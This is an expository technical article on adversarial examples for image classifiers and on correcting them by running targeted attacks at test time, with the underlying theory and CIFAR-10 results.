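# Using adversarial attacks to correct adversarial examples, and how attackers adapt

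## What is an adversarial example, and what would it mean to correct one?

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, gets it wrong. For example, a person sees the same dog in the original and the altered copy, but the model labels the original "dog" and the copy "truck". A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the idea to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. The study of adversarial examples became its own field after Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a change too small to see could alter a neural network's prediction almost at will. They named these inputs and noticed that an image built to fool one network often fools another with a different number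 of layers or different training data.

Most defences try to build a model that such changes do not fool. A smaller group runs an adversarial attack on each incoming image, usually to push it toward a region where the model is confident, and then classifies the result. Whether this corrects an adversarial example depends on which label the model assigns in that region and on what the attacker knew when making the image.

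### Probabilities and small changes

A neural-network classifier computes one number for each label, called the label's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. $F(x)_i$ denotes the probability of label $i$ at input $x$. The classifier outputs the label with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) stressed that models often misclassify adversarial examples with high confidence.

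Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, so the model receives 3,072 numbers. Each number is a whole value from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255. The standard attack may move every one of the 3,072 numbers by up to 8/255, about 3% of the full range. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe this as the most common setting for CIFAR. An attack on an image $x$ with correct label $y$ succeeds if it finds a change $\delta$ such that

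$$\arg\max_i F(x+\delta)_i \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta .$$

The symbol $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number, and $\eta$ is the attack radius, here 8/255. Some researchers instead limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation or the number of pixels it changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that no such measure matches human perception perfectly, so 8/255 is best read as a convention that makes results comparable.

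Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect of such small changes to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. Thousands of tiny changes can all push the output the same way, and their effects add up. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. To map the region that a network confidently assigns to one label, they repeatedly started from random noise and altered it until the label's probability passed 0.9. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this region spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural photographs of a class varied along only 10 or 20. A region that spreads across nearly every dimension passes close to every picture, including pictures of something else. The network classified 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but none under attack at 8/255.

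### How an attack finds the change

Attackers use a loss function to calculate how to change the image. This is typically the cross-entropy $L(x,y) = -\log F(x)_y$, which is small when the model gives label $y$ a high probability. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows whether slightly increasing each of the image's 3,072 numbers would raise or lower the loss.

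The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every number once, by the full radius, in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and can change course between them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. One step is

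$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the attack radius back to its edge. With a radius of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, which Mądry and colleagues used in training, a pixel value of 100 can increase to 102, 104, 106 and then 108. The projection then keeps it at 108 until the gradient changes sign.

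This version of the attack is untargeted. It lowers the model's confidence in the true label and accepts whichever wrong label takes over. A targeted attack picks a label $c$ and goes down the loss on that label:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t - \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, c)\big).$$

The sign and the label have changed, and each step now raises $F(x)_c$. The label $c$ need not be wrong, so a defender can start from the suspect image, choose a label and take the same steps to look for a nearby point where the model is more confident.

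The 2016 Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the sum of two terms, without limiting the change to a fixed radius. The first term is the size of the change, and the second is a constant times the amount by which the highest logit among the other labels still exceeds the target label's logit. To seek high-confidence errors, an attacker can require the target's logit to lead by a chosen margin.

### Training against attacks, and measuring the result

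The best-established defence puts the attack inside the training process. Mądry and colleagues state adversarial training as a minimum over models of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum finds the worst allowed change to each training image, and the outer minimum adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that this change does little harm. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on every batch and updates the model on the attacked images with their correct labels. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the weaker one-step method at a large radius, the network learned to handle that method's narrow range of changes but had no resistance to PGD.

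Adversarial training is slow and reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy on such images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Adversarial training also lowers models' confidence in their predictions. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust networks have 60 to 70% confidence on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%.

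Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly whatever allowed change the attacker makes. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The attack may have missed harmful changes to some of those images, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack gives a looser bound. For example, the same network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against the one-step method, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20. The first result alone would overstate the network's robust accuracy by at least ten points.

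Partly for this reason, the public leaderboard RobustBench scores all its models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are refinements of PGD, one untargeted and one targeted. The third is a targeted attack that looks for the nearest boundary between labels, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. AutoAttack became popular because of its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and mixture of methods, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled the leaderboard's results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The 98 models average 53.44% robust accuracy, and the most robust reaches 75.28%. That model scores 93.6% on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best classifier without adversarial training. It still misclassifies about one image in four under attack, which explains the appeal of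 adding a defense at test time.

RobustBench does not admit defences that run an optimisation while they classify. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that such optimisation can stop standard attacks, including AutoAttack, from working properly. The robust accuracy reported for such a defence is only as reliable as the attack its evaluators devised for it.

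### Classify, reject or correct

A system that receives a suspect image can classify it as it is, relying on the model's training, or refuse to answer. It can also try to work out the label the image had before any tampering, which *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) calls rectification.

Refusing to classify a suspicious image is often sensible. For example, a face-recognition gate should stay closed when a photograph is doubtful. Morimoto and colleagues use a stop sign to show where refusal is not enough. If someone alters the sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, a car that detects the tampering and discards the image will not stop at the junction. Braking whenever tampering is detected is also dangerous, because the altered sign may have been a speed limit, and the car would then halt where nobody expects it to. To respond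 correctly, the car has to identify the original sign.

The example only partly matches present-day roads. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. In 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, the attack had no effect, and in the other two it worked reliably. One likely reason for the failures is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so an attack that hides a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. Stickers also change a small area drastically, so the limit of 8/255 per value does not describe them. The example's point still holds, because some systems must act on an answer, and for them answering "I don't know" has consequences.

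*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that the gap in difficulty between correction and rejection is smaller than it looks. Correction looks much harder because a system that can reject images only has to avoid giving wrong labels, while a corrector has to give the right label for every altered version of an image. The proof uses a search. It starts with a detector that is reliable up to 8/255, meaning that it labels the clean image correctly and, for any change up to that size, either gives the right label or rejects. The attacker can change a clean image by at most 4/255.

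- If the detector accepts the altered image, its label is right.
- If the detector rejects the altered image, look within 4/255 of that image for any point that the detector accepts, and use the label it gives there.

At least one such point exists, because the clean image is within the search radius. Any point the search finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the clean image, and every label the detector gives within that distance is correct. So a reliable detector at one radius can be turned into a reliable corrector at half that radius.

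The search is difficult because no known efficient method is guaranteed to find an input that a neural network accepts. Tramèr therefore uses the result to test whether claims about detectors are plausible. Of 14 published detectors, 12 had claims that would imply a corrector far more robust than any known classifier, which is a good reason to doubt those claims.

Practical defences also search the neighbourhood of an input, but without the guarantees. They add a search to an existing classifier, called the base model, and the attack algorithm that carries out the search is called the inner attack. Search-based correction is the whole procedure of altering the input by optimisation at test time and classifying the result. It commonly uses the base model's confidence in place of a perfect detector. *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*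 (Wu, Jang and colleagues, 2018) starts with a rule that rejects any input on which the model's confidence falls below a threshold, then replaces the rejection with a search for a more confident point nearby. Search-based correction can fail because gradient steps may miss the right point or because a confident point may have the wrong label.

A defence that searches from every input may also push a correctly classified clean image over a decision boundary. To avoid this, Tramèr's construction leaves accepted inputs unchanged, and Morimoto and colleagues place their corrector behind a separate detector.

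### What the attacker knows

Even an attacker who can only submit images and see the labels that come back can mount an attack. One method starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it along the boundary between labels toward the original image, keeping only steps that preserve the error. NIST reports that recent attacks without inside knowledge typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Because the labels come from the complete system, a label-only attack tests the defence as well as the base model, even if the attacker doesn't know the defence exists.

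Other attackers have the base model but don't know that a defence surrounds it. They run PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack on the base model and submit the result, which makes it a transfer attack on the defended system. An attacker who knows the whole defence can design an adaptive attack. In the threat model of Croce and colleagues, this attacker knows that the system optimises at test time, has the parameters of every network, and lacks only the state of the random number generator. Gradients through the optimisation may be useless or noisy, but the techniques BPDA and EoT can supply workable substitutes.

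How much an attacker knows about a defense can decide whether the attack succeeds. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors, including a handwritten-digit classifier that Grosse and colleagues had trained to assign adversarial examples to a separate class. It detected 98.5% of the adversarial images that Carlini and Wagner had made against the undefended model. When they attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average Euclidean size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

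Few real attackers have complete knowledge, and NIST considers attacks without it the most practical. Evaluators still assume complete knowledge to measure a system's worst-case performance. A fully informed attacker can always use an attack that ignores the defence, such as a transfer attack, so robust accuracy against that attacker can't be higher than accuracy under the transfer attack, and it may be far lower.

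## How can a targeted attack be run as a defence?

A targeted attack makes a model confident in a label the attacker chooses. A defender who doesn't know the right label can run the same attack once for every label and compare how confident the model becomes and how much the image has to change. *Manifold Assumption and Defenses Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Wu, Jang and colleagues, 2017) first proposed this, and in 2018 Wu and colleagues presented it as a framework named Highly Confident Near Neighbor. The framework assumes that a good model has high confidence on natural images and low confidence on the tampered images around them, so if the model is confident at a point near a suspect input, its label there is probably right.

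### The objective and its two variants

Let $x$ be the input that the defence receives, whether clean or attacked, and let $z$ be a possible replacement for it. The framework picks the replacement

$$z^* = \arg\max_{\|z-x\|\le \xi}\Big(\max_i F(z)_i \;-\; \lambda\,\|z-x\|\Big).$$

The first term is the base model's confidence at $z$. The second subtracts a penalty for distance, weighted by $\lambda \ge 0$. The search radius $\xi$ is the largest change the defence may make. The system then outputs the base model's label for $z^*$, without changing the base model.

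As in Tramèr's construction, the candidates include the clean image if $\xi$ is at least the attack radius $\eta$, but they also include images up to $\eta + \xi$ away from it.

With $\lambda = 0$, the framework becomes the Most Confident Neighbor objective. The defence then takes the most confident point within distance $\xi$, with no preference for closer points.

The Nearest Confident Neighbor objective fixes the confidence and minimises the distance:

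$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|z-x\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i F(z)_i \ge p .$$

Here $p$ is a confidence threshold, such as 0.9. An input that already meets the threshold is its own nearest confident neighbour, so the defence returns it unchanged. This protects clean images that the model classifies with high confidence, but it also lets through adversarial examples with confidence above $p$.

The two variants are closely related. Suppose $z^*$ maximises the general objective for some positive $\lambda$, with confidence $q$ at distance $d$. No point within distance $d$ can have confidence above $q$, because it would have scored higher. For the same reason, no point closer than $d$ can have confidence $q$ or more. So $z^*$ is also the most confident neighbour within radius $d$ and the nearest neighbour with confidence $q$. Wu and colleagues derive the connection by turning each variant's constraint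 into a penalty, which gives the same formula both times. But because a neural network's confidence rises and falls irregularly, some solutions of the two variants do not maximise the general objective for any $\lambda$.

### Why each search is a targeted attack

The objective contains one maximum over images and another over labels. Their order makes no difference to the result, so the defence can take the labels one at a time. For $\lambda = 0$, this means solving the following problem for each label $t$:

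$$z_t = \arg\max_{\|z-x\|\le \xi} F(z)_t .$$

Targeted PGD addresses this problem, with $t$ as the target label. An attacker starts from a clean image and stays within $\eta$ of it, while the defender starts from the received image and stays within $\xi$ of it. Attack software takes an image, a radius and a target label as input, so the defender can use it without modification. Wu and colleagues point out that any targeted attack can be used this way, including the Carlini-Wagner attack.

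The full procedure has four steps:

1. For each label $t$, run a targeted attack from $x$ toward $t$ and record the end point $z_t$.
2. Give each end point the score $F(z_t)_t - \lambda\|z_t - x\|$.
3. Keep the end point with the highest score.
4. Classify that point with the base model.

The defence also runs a search for the label that the model already predicts. Otherwise, that label's starting confidence would be compared with the other labels' confidences after hundreds of steps of optimisation.

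### An invented example

Suppose a ten-label classifier gives a suspect image a probability of 0.55 for "dog" and 0.42 for "cat" (all numbers in this example are invented). The search toward "cat" reaches a confidence of 0.97 after moving the image a distance of 0.010, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The search toward "dog" reaches 0.83 at a distance of 0.002. The searches toward the other eight labels end with low scores.

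| Search toward | Confidence reached | Distance | Score with λ = 0 | Score with λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.97 | 0.010 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Dog | 0.83 | 0.002 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

With $\lambda = 0$ the system answers "cat". With $\lambda = 20$ the longer move costs "cat" 0.20 and the shorter one costs "dog" only 0.04, so the system answers "dog". The answer changes at $\lambda = 17.5$. (The example keeps the end points fixed. In practice a search with a distance penalty might stop earlier.)

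A distance of 0.002 is about half of one brightness level out of 255, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. Carlini and Wagner have to round their attacked images to whole levels, and sometimes repair the damage caused by rounding. A defender can skip both steps because the altered image goes straight into the base model.

The better value of $\lambda$ depends on whether the image was attacked. If an attacker altered a photograph of a cat so that the model labels it a dog, $\lambda = 0$ undoes the attack. If the image is a clean but unclear photograph of a dog, the same setting introduces a mistake. A similar mistake occurred in the first tests by Wu and colleagues. The model had correctly labelled a clean photograph of a cat with about 50% confidence, but the search moved it to a point that the model classified as a frog with about 75% confidence. Their 2018 experiments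 use only $\lambda = 0$, so they don't show how large a distance penalty should be.

### Choosing the inner attack

PGD suits the Most Confident Neighbor objective because both work within a fixed radius. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises the distance plus a constant $c$ times a loss, is closer to the objective with a distance penalty. Maximising $F(z)_t - \lambda\|z-x\|$ is the same as minimising

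$$\|z-x\| - \tfrac{1}{\lambda}F(z)_t ,$$

so $c$ plays the part of $1/\lambda$. A penalty of $\lambda = 20$ corresponds to $c = 0.05$.

The attack can also search for the nearest confident neighbour. One of the seven loss functions Carlini and Wagner compared was $\max(0.5 - F(z)_t,\, 0)$, which falls to zero once the target label's probability reaches 0.5. After that, the attack only has to reduce the distance. Replacing 0.5 with $p$ gives the threshold in the Nearest Confident Neighbor objective. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar method that squares the shortfall and increases its weight until the search finds a point that meets the threshold. A label is ruled out if no point near the input meets the threshold for it.

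However, losses built on raw probabilities can work badly. When Carlini and Wagner attacked a handwritten-digit classifier with randomly chosen target labels, the 0.5 loss produced an adversarial example in only 55% to 71% of cases, depending on how they kept the pixel values valid. A loss on the logits always produced one. When the model considers a label very unlikely, a small change in the image hardly changes that label's probability, so $c$ had to be enormous, about a million on average, before the search moved at all. Once the probability starts to climb, its gradient grows very quickly, and with such a large $c$, distance has almost no effect on the search.

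A defender faces the same difficulty when the right label starts with a tiny probability. PGD largely avoids it because it uses only the signs of the gradient. The gradient of $F(z)_t$ equals $F(z)_t$ times the gradient of $\log F(z)_t$, so the two gradients have the same signs.

When the Carlini-Wagner attack uses logits, attackers often set the required lead of the target's logit to zero, since they only need the target label to rank first. Zero is a poor choice for a defender because the attack leaves the input unchanged if the target is the label the model already predicts, and for any other target it can stop just past the decision boundary, where the model is still unsure. If only two labels have significant probability, a lead of 3 corresponds to a confidence of about 95%.

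Gradient-based attacks may also stop at a local peak, a point where every small step lowers the target label's probability although a better point exists elsewhere. Wu and colleagues observe that the defence can still succeed. With $\lambda = 0$, it does so if the lowest peak for the right label is higher than the highest peak for any wrong one. If every "cat" peak within the search radius were above 0.9 and no "dog" peak were above 0.83, the system would answer "cat" wherever the two searches stopped. Starting each search from several random points makes it less likely to end at a poor peak, but multiplies the computation needed.

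### The cost, and a shortcut through entropy

In their 2018 experiments, Wu and colleagues ran 500 steps of PGD for each label. Each step requires a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to compute the gradient, while ordinary classification needs only one forward pass. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so each image takes 5,000 gradient steps. ImageNet, a standard collection of larger photographs, has 1,000 labels and would need 500,000 steps per image. A defender can run the searches in parallel to save time, but the total computation stays the same.

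The Carlini-Wagner attack can be far slower. To compare loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ for each target, with 10,000 steps for each value. They found that 1,000 steps usually came close to the final result, so a defender could save much of that time. In their 2017 experiments, Wu and colleagues used a weakened, faster version of the attack as the defence, but still tested only 150 images because of the running time.

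| Search | Gradient steps, 10 labels | Gradient steps, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD toward each label, 500 steps | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner toward each label, 20 × 10,000 steps | 2 million | 200 million |
| One entropy search, 500 steps | 500 | 500 |

On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner saved time by trying a random 100 of the 1,000 labels as targets. This works for an attacker because almost any wrong label is good enough, but a defender needs the correct label and may miss it by skipping the other 900.

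Wu and colleagues suggest a different saving, which is to replace the maximum over labels with the entropy of the model's probabilities:

$$H(F(z)) = -\sum_i F(z)_i \log F(z)_i .$$

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when every label has an equal share (about 2.3 for ten labels and 6.9 for 1,000). The defence searches for the point within $\xi$ where entropy is lowest. The formula does not single out any label, so the defence needs only one search instead of one per label. If that search takes 500 steps, the total stays at 500 however many labels there are.

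Low entropy guarantees high confidence, because minus the logarithm of the largest probability is never greater than the entropy. A point with an entropy of 0.1 therefore has a confidence of at least $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90. *Segmentation with mixed supervision* (2021), a paper on training networks to outline objects in images, uses this inequality.

The trouble is that a single search tends to strengthen whichever label is already on top. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) derives how entropy responds to each label's logit. Writing $F_c$ for the probability of label $c$ and $o_c$ for its logit, the derivative is

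$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial o_c} = F_c\,(-H - \log F_c).$$

Lowering the entropy therefore raises the logits of labels with a probability above $e^{-H}$ and lowers the rest. In the invented example, suppose the other eight labels share the remaining 0.03 equally. The entropy is then about 0.86, and the threshold $e^{-H}$ is about 0.423. "Dog", at 0.55, is well above the threshold, so its logit clearly rises. "Cat", at 0.42, is just below it, so its logit falls very slightly. As "dog" gains probability, the entropy falls, the threshold rises and "cat" drops further behind. The search would probably end near the "dog" point, with confidence 0.83, and never reach the "cat" point, with confidence 0.97, which the label-by-label search found.

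*Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (2023) makes the argument more generally, showing that entropy falls if the largest probability rises while all the others fall. Both papers update a model to suit new data, whereas the defence changes the image and leaves the model alone. Changing the pixels shifts many logits together, so an entropy search can sometimes cross into another label's region. But after a successful attack the top label is wrong, and the search initially favours it. Wu and colleagues search label by label in their experiments, so their results do not show how much accuracy an entropy search would lose.

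### Defences that search with a generative model

Other defences from 2017 and 2018 also move a suspect input before classifying it, but they use a second model, trained on natural images, to decide where the input should go. Researchers call the set of natural images the data manifold, because they assume that such images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count would allow. *MagNet* (2017) brings the input closer to the manifold by passing it through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. *PixelDefend* (2017) searches within a fixed radius, as the Most Confident Neighbor objective does, but maximises the probability that a generative model gives to the image itself. Gradient steps often lowered that probability, so the method adjusts the pixel values one after another. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, find the image closest to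 the input that a trained generator can produce, and classify that image. All three can protect a classifier whose own confidence is unreliable. Highly Confident Near Neighbor needs no second model, but it depends entirely on the base model's confidence, so Wu and colleagues wrap it around an adversarially trained network. A search that relies on a generative model can also go wrong. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, prove that if a continuous generator draws its random inputs from fewer clusters than the data has separate classes, it also produces images that belong to no class. Attackers who knew how these defences worked got past them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports an attack that cut the accuracy of an ordinary classifier behind PixelDefend to 9% on CIFAR-10, at a radius of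 about 8/255. More recent defences use diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it step by step. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, reduced the robust accuracy of one of them from a reported 70.64% to 42.75% by computing exact gradients through all of its steps.

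## Why should the more confident region be the right one?

A search guided by the base model's confidence helps only if the most confident point nearby usually has the right label. There is little reason to expect this with an ordinary network, because Salvatore and colleagues found that its confident region for each label passes close to every picture. Wu and colleagues argue that adversarially trained networks are different. They reason that if natural images of cats and dogs lie on separate surfaces (manifolds), and a model is confident only near those surfaces, then its confident regions for "cat" and "dog" must also lie apart.

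### The separation property

To make this idea measurable, take a clean image $x$ with the right label $y$ and consider every point within distance $\delta$ of it. Call the image bad if any wrong label reaches probability $p$ at any of those points. A model has $(p, q, \delta)$-separation if the chance of drawing a bad image is at most $q$:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,\exists\, x',\ y' \neq y:\ \|x'-x\| \le \delta,\ F(x')_{y'} \ge p\,\big] \le q .$$

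In other words, with probability at least $1-q$ over test images, no wrong label reaches confidence $p$ within distance $\delta$. With $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.1$ and $\delta = 8/255$, an attacker could make the model 90% confident in a wrong label for at most one image in ten. The attacker might still make the model 60% confident in a wrong label for many of the others.

The definition does not refer to the correct label, so a useless model that gave each of ten labels a probability of 0.1 everywhere would have perfect separation at $p = 0.9$.

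### What a low adversarial loss guarantees

Suppose the average worst-case loss that adversarial training minimises is at most $\varepsilon$ at radius $\delta$, with cross-entropy as the loss. Wu and colleagues derive separation in three steps:

1. If an image is bad, a wrong label has probability $p$ or more at some point within $\delta$. Probabilities add up to 1, so the right label has at most $1-p$ there.
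2. The loss at that point is therefore at least $-\log(1-p)$, and the worst loss for the image is at least as large.
3. Markov's inequality states that if a quantity is never negative and averages $\varepsilon$, it reaches $a$ or more in at most a fraction $\varepsilon/a$ of cases. Setting $a = -\log(1-p)$ gives

$$q \le \frac{\varepsilon}{-\log(1-p)} .$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bound works out as follows.

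| Confidence in a wrong label, p | Smallest possible loss | Largest share of bad images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.11 |

An average loss of 0.5 can come from many mild errors or a few severe ones, which is why the bound tightens as $p$ rises. This value is not pessimistic for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' network misclassified 54.2% of test images under 20-step PGD, and each error has a loss of at least 0.69, so the network's average worst-case loss was at least 0.38.

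The bound of 0.72 also applies to errors of any confidence, because the right label has a probability of at most 0.5 whenever the model misclassifies a point. Wu and colleagues show that this bound is the best possible without further assumptions. A model with a fairly low adversarial loss may therefore have unconfident errors close to most images, but its confident errors must be rarer. Rejection and search are both meant to exploit that difference.

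The theorem sets a numerical limit on how common confident errors are. Even without the theorem, errors at 0.99 confidence or above can't be more common than errors at 0.9 or above, because they are a subset of them. This is true of any model, however it was trained. The limit doesn't show that a confident prediction is probably right, because that also depends on how many correct predictions are confident.

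That limit depends on the loss on new images under the strongest possible attack, whereas a developer observes the loss on training images under PGD. These losses can differ widely. Tramèr notes that adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, far higher than on its test images.

The bound also depends on the loss. With the squared loss $(1-F(x)_y)^2$, it becomes $\varepsilon/p^2$, which never falls below $\varepsilon$. With cross-entropy, it approaches zero as $p$ approaches 1, but slowly. Raising the confidence from 0.99 to 0.9999 only halves it.

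### From separation to a corrected label

Since the search can end as far as $\eta + \xi$ from the clean image, separation has to hold over that whole distance:

$$\delta \ge \eta + \xi .$$

If the clean image is not bad, no wrong label reaches probability $p$ at any point the search can visit, so the right label has the highest probability found there if it reaches $p$ at any of those points. Wu and colleagues therefore add the assumption that, for every image that is not bad and every version of it the attacker can make, some point within $\xi$ of that version gives the right label a probability of at least $p$. If this holds and the search finds the most confident point, the defence outputs the right label for at least a fraction $1-q$ of images. For those images, the wrong labels have a combined probability of at most $1-p$ at the chosen point.

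Adversarial training does not guarantee the added assumption. The obvious candidate for a confident point is the clean image, but the model gives its correct label a probability below 0.9 whenever the loss there exceeds $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105. If the average loss is 0.5, Markov's inequality bounds the share of such images by $0.5/0.105$, or about 4.7, which is uninformative because a share can never exceed 1.

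Relying on the clean image also restricts the attack radius, because it requires $\xi \ge \eta$. Given the condition on $\delta$, $\eta$ can then be at most half of $\delta$. Tramèr's construction has the same factor of two, which he compares to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Correcting the standard attack at 8/255 would require separation up to 16/255, twice the usual training radius.

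If a defender chooses a smaller search radius than the attacker's, such as 2/255 against 6/255, the clean image might be out of reach. The defence would then need another confident, correct point closer to the attacked image. Such a point may not exist, because small changes can also make a model underconfident in a correct answer. Cheng, Modi and colleagues designed an attack that exposes this underconfidence and trained on the examples it produces alongside ordinary adversarial examples (*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, 2025).

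### Tests on CIFAR-10

Wu and colleagues tested separation on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network and on an ordinary version of it. For each of 300 random test images, they used a modified Carlini-Wagner attack to look for an image within a distance of 0.030, roughly the training radius, that the network would give a wrong label with a confidence of at least 0.9. The attack succeeded for 26 images on the adversarially trained network and for 277 on the ordinary one.

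They conclude from the 26 successes (8.7%) that, with 90% probability, at most 18.7% of images are bad. The extra ten percentage points account for sampling error but not for bad images that the attack missed, and the next experiment suggests that it missed many.

In that experiment, the system rejected every input on which the network's confidence was below a threshold $p$. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 test images that the network classified correctly and ran PGD toward each of the nine wrong labels, with 100 steps from each of 10 random starts. They kept the most confident error for each image, so the attack was designed to get past the rejection rule. The table gives the share of images for which the system accepted that error.

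| Attack radius | No rejection | p = 0.90 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 9% | 3.8% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 26.8% | 16.0% |

At a threshold of $p = 0.95$, rejection removed nine-tenths of the errors at radius 0.010 but less than a quarter of them at 0.030. In the same two tests, the system also rejected 17.5% and 14.0% of the clean images that the network had classified correctly. At a threshold of 0.99, it rejected about a quarter of them. On the ordinary network, even that threshold only reduced errors from 99.3% to 98.9% at the smallest radius.

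The 29.7% in the bottom row and the 26 images out of 300 measure nearly the same thing, which is how often an attack found a wrong label with at least 0.9 confidence within 0.030 on the same network. But the 29.7% is more than three times as high, and well above the supposed ceiling of 18.7%. PGD probably missed some errors too, since the accuracies Mądry and colleagues report imply that an attack at 8/255 can make the network misclassify nearly half of the images it initially gets right, compared with 34.7% here.

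These results limit how much the theorem can explain. Suppose the attack and search radii are both 0.015, so separation must hold up to 0.030. At $p = 0.99$, 16.0% of the images are bad at that distance, so the guarantee covers at most 84.0%. At $p = 0.90$, it covers at most 70.3%. But even without the search, the network classifies 86% of these images correctly under attack at 0.015. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement at any of the three thresholds.

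With both radii at 0.010, the search could improve slightly on the network alone. At $p = 0.95$, 9% of the images are bad within 0.020, which leaves up to 91%, compared with the network's 89%. But to reach 91%, the search would have to find a confident, correct point even for many of the roughly 14% of clean images whose own confidence is below 0.95. A search can do better than its guarantee, because from any one attacked image it covers only part of the neighbourhood in which a wrong label might become confident. Experiments are needed to show whether it does.

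Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure near 0.030. Gradient descent may be unable to search such a large neighbourhood during training, so the network learns to behave well only close to each image. The training objective may also be too demanding, because a neighbourhood of that size includes images that are almost random noise. They suggest enforcing the right label only within a small distance, such as 0.01, and training for low confidence beyond it, so that moving towards higher confidence leads back to a trusted region.

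The second explanation is hard to accept in full. A photograph stays recognisable when every pixel value changes by about 3%, and the best network on RobustBench now withstands attacks of that size (8/255) on about three-quarters of test images. Much of the problem must have come from the particular network and its training.

### Training for low confidence

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, tried something close to the suggested remedy. They trained a network to spread its probability more evenly over all labels as an attacked image moves away from the clean one. At distance $d$ from the clean image, with training radius $r$, the target gives the right label a weight of $(1 - d/r)^{10}$ and divides the rest equally among all the labels. At half the radius, that weight is about 0.001.

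This worked well against some kinds of attack that were not used in training. When Stutz and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the change to 2 on CIFAR-10, the new method had an error rate of 52.2%, compared with 98.3% for standard adversarial training. Both systems rejected low-confidence inputs, using a threshold that rejected at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. Against the attack used in training, with a radius of 0.03, the new method had a higher error rate than standard adversarial training, 68.4% compared with 59.9%.

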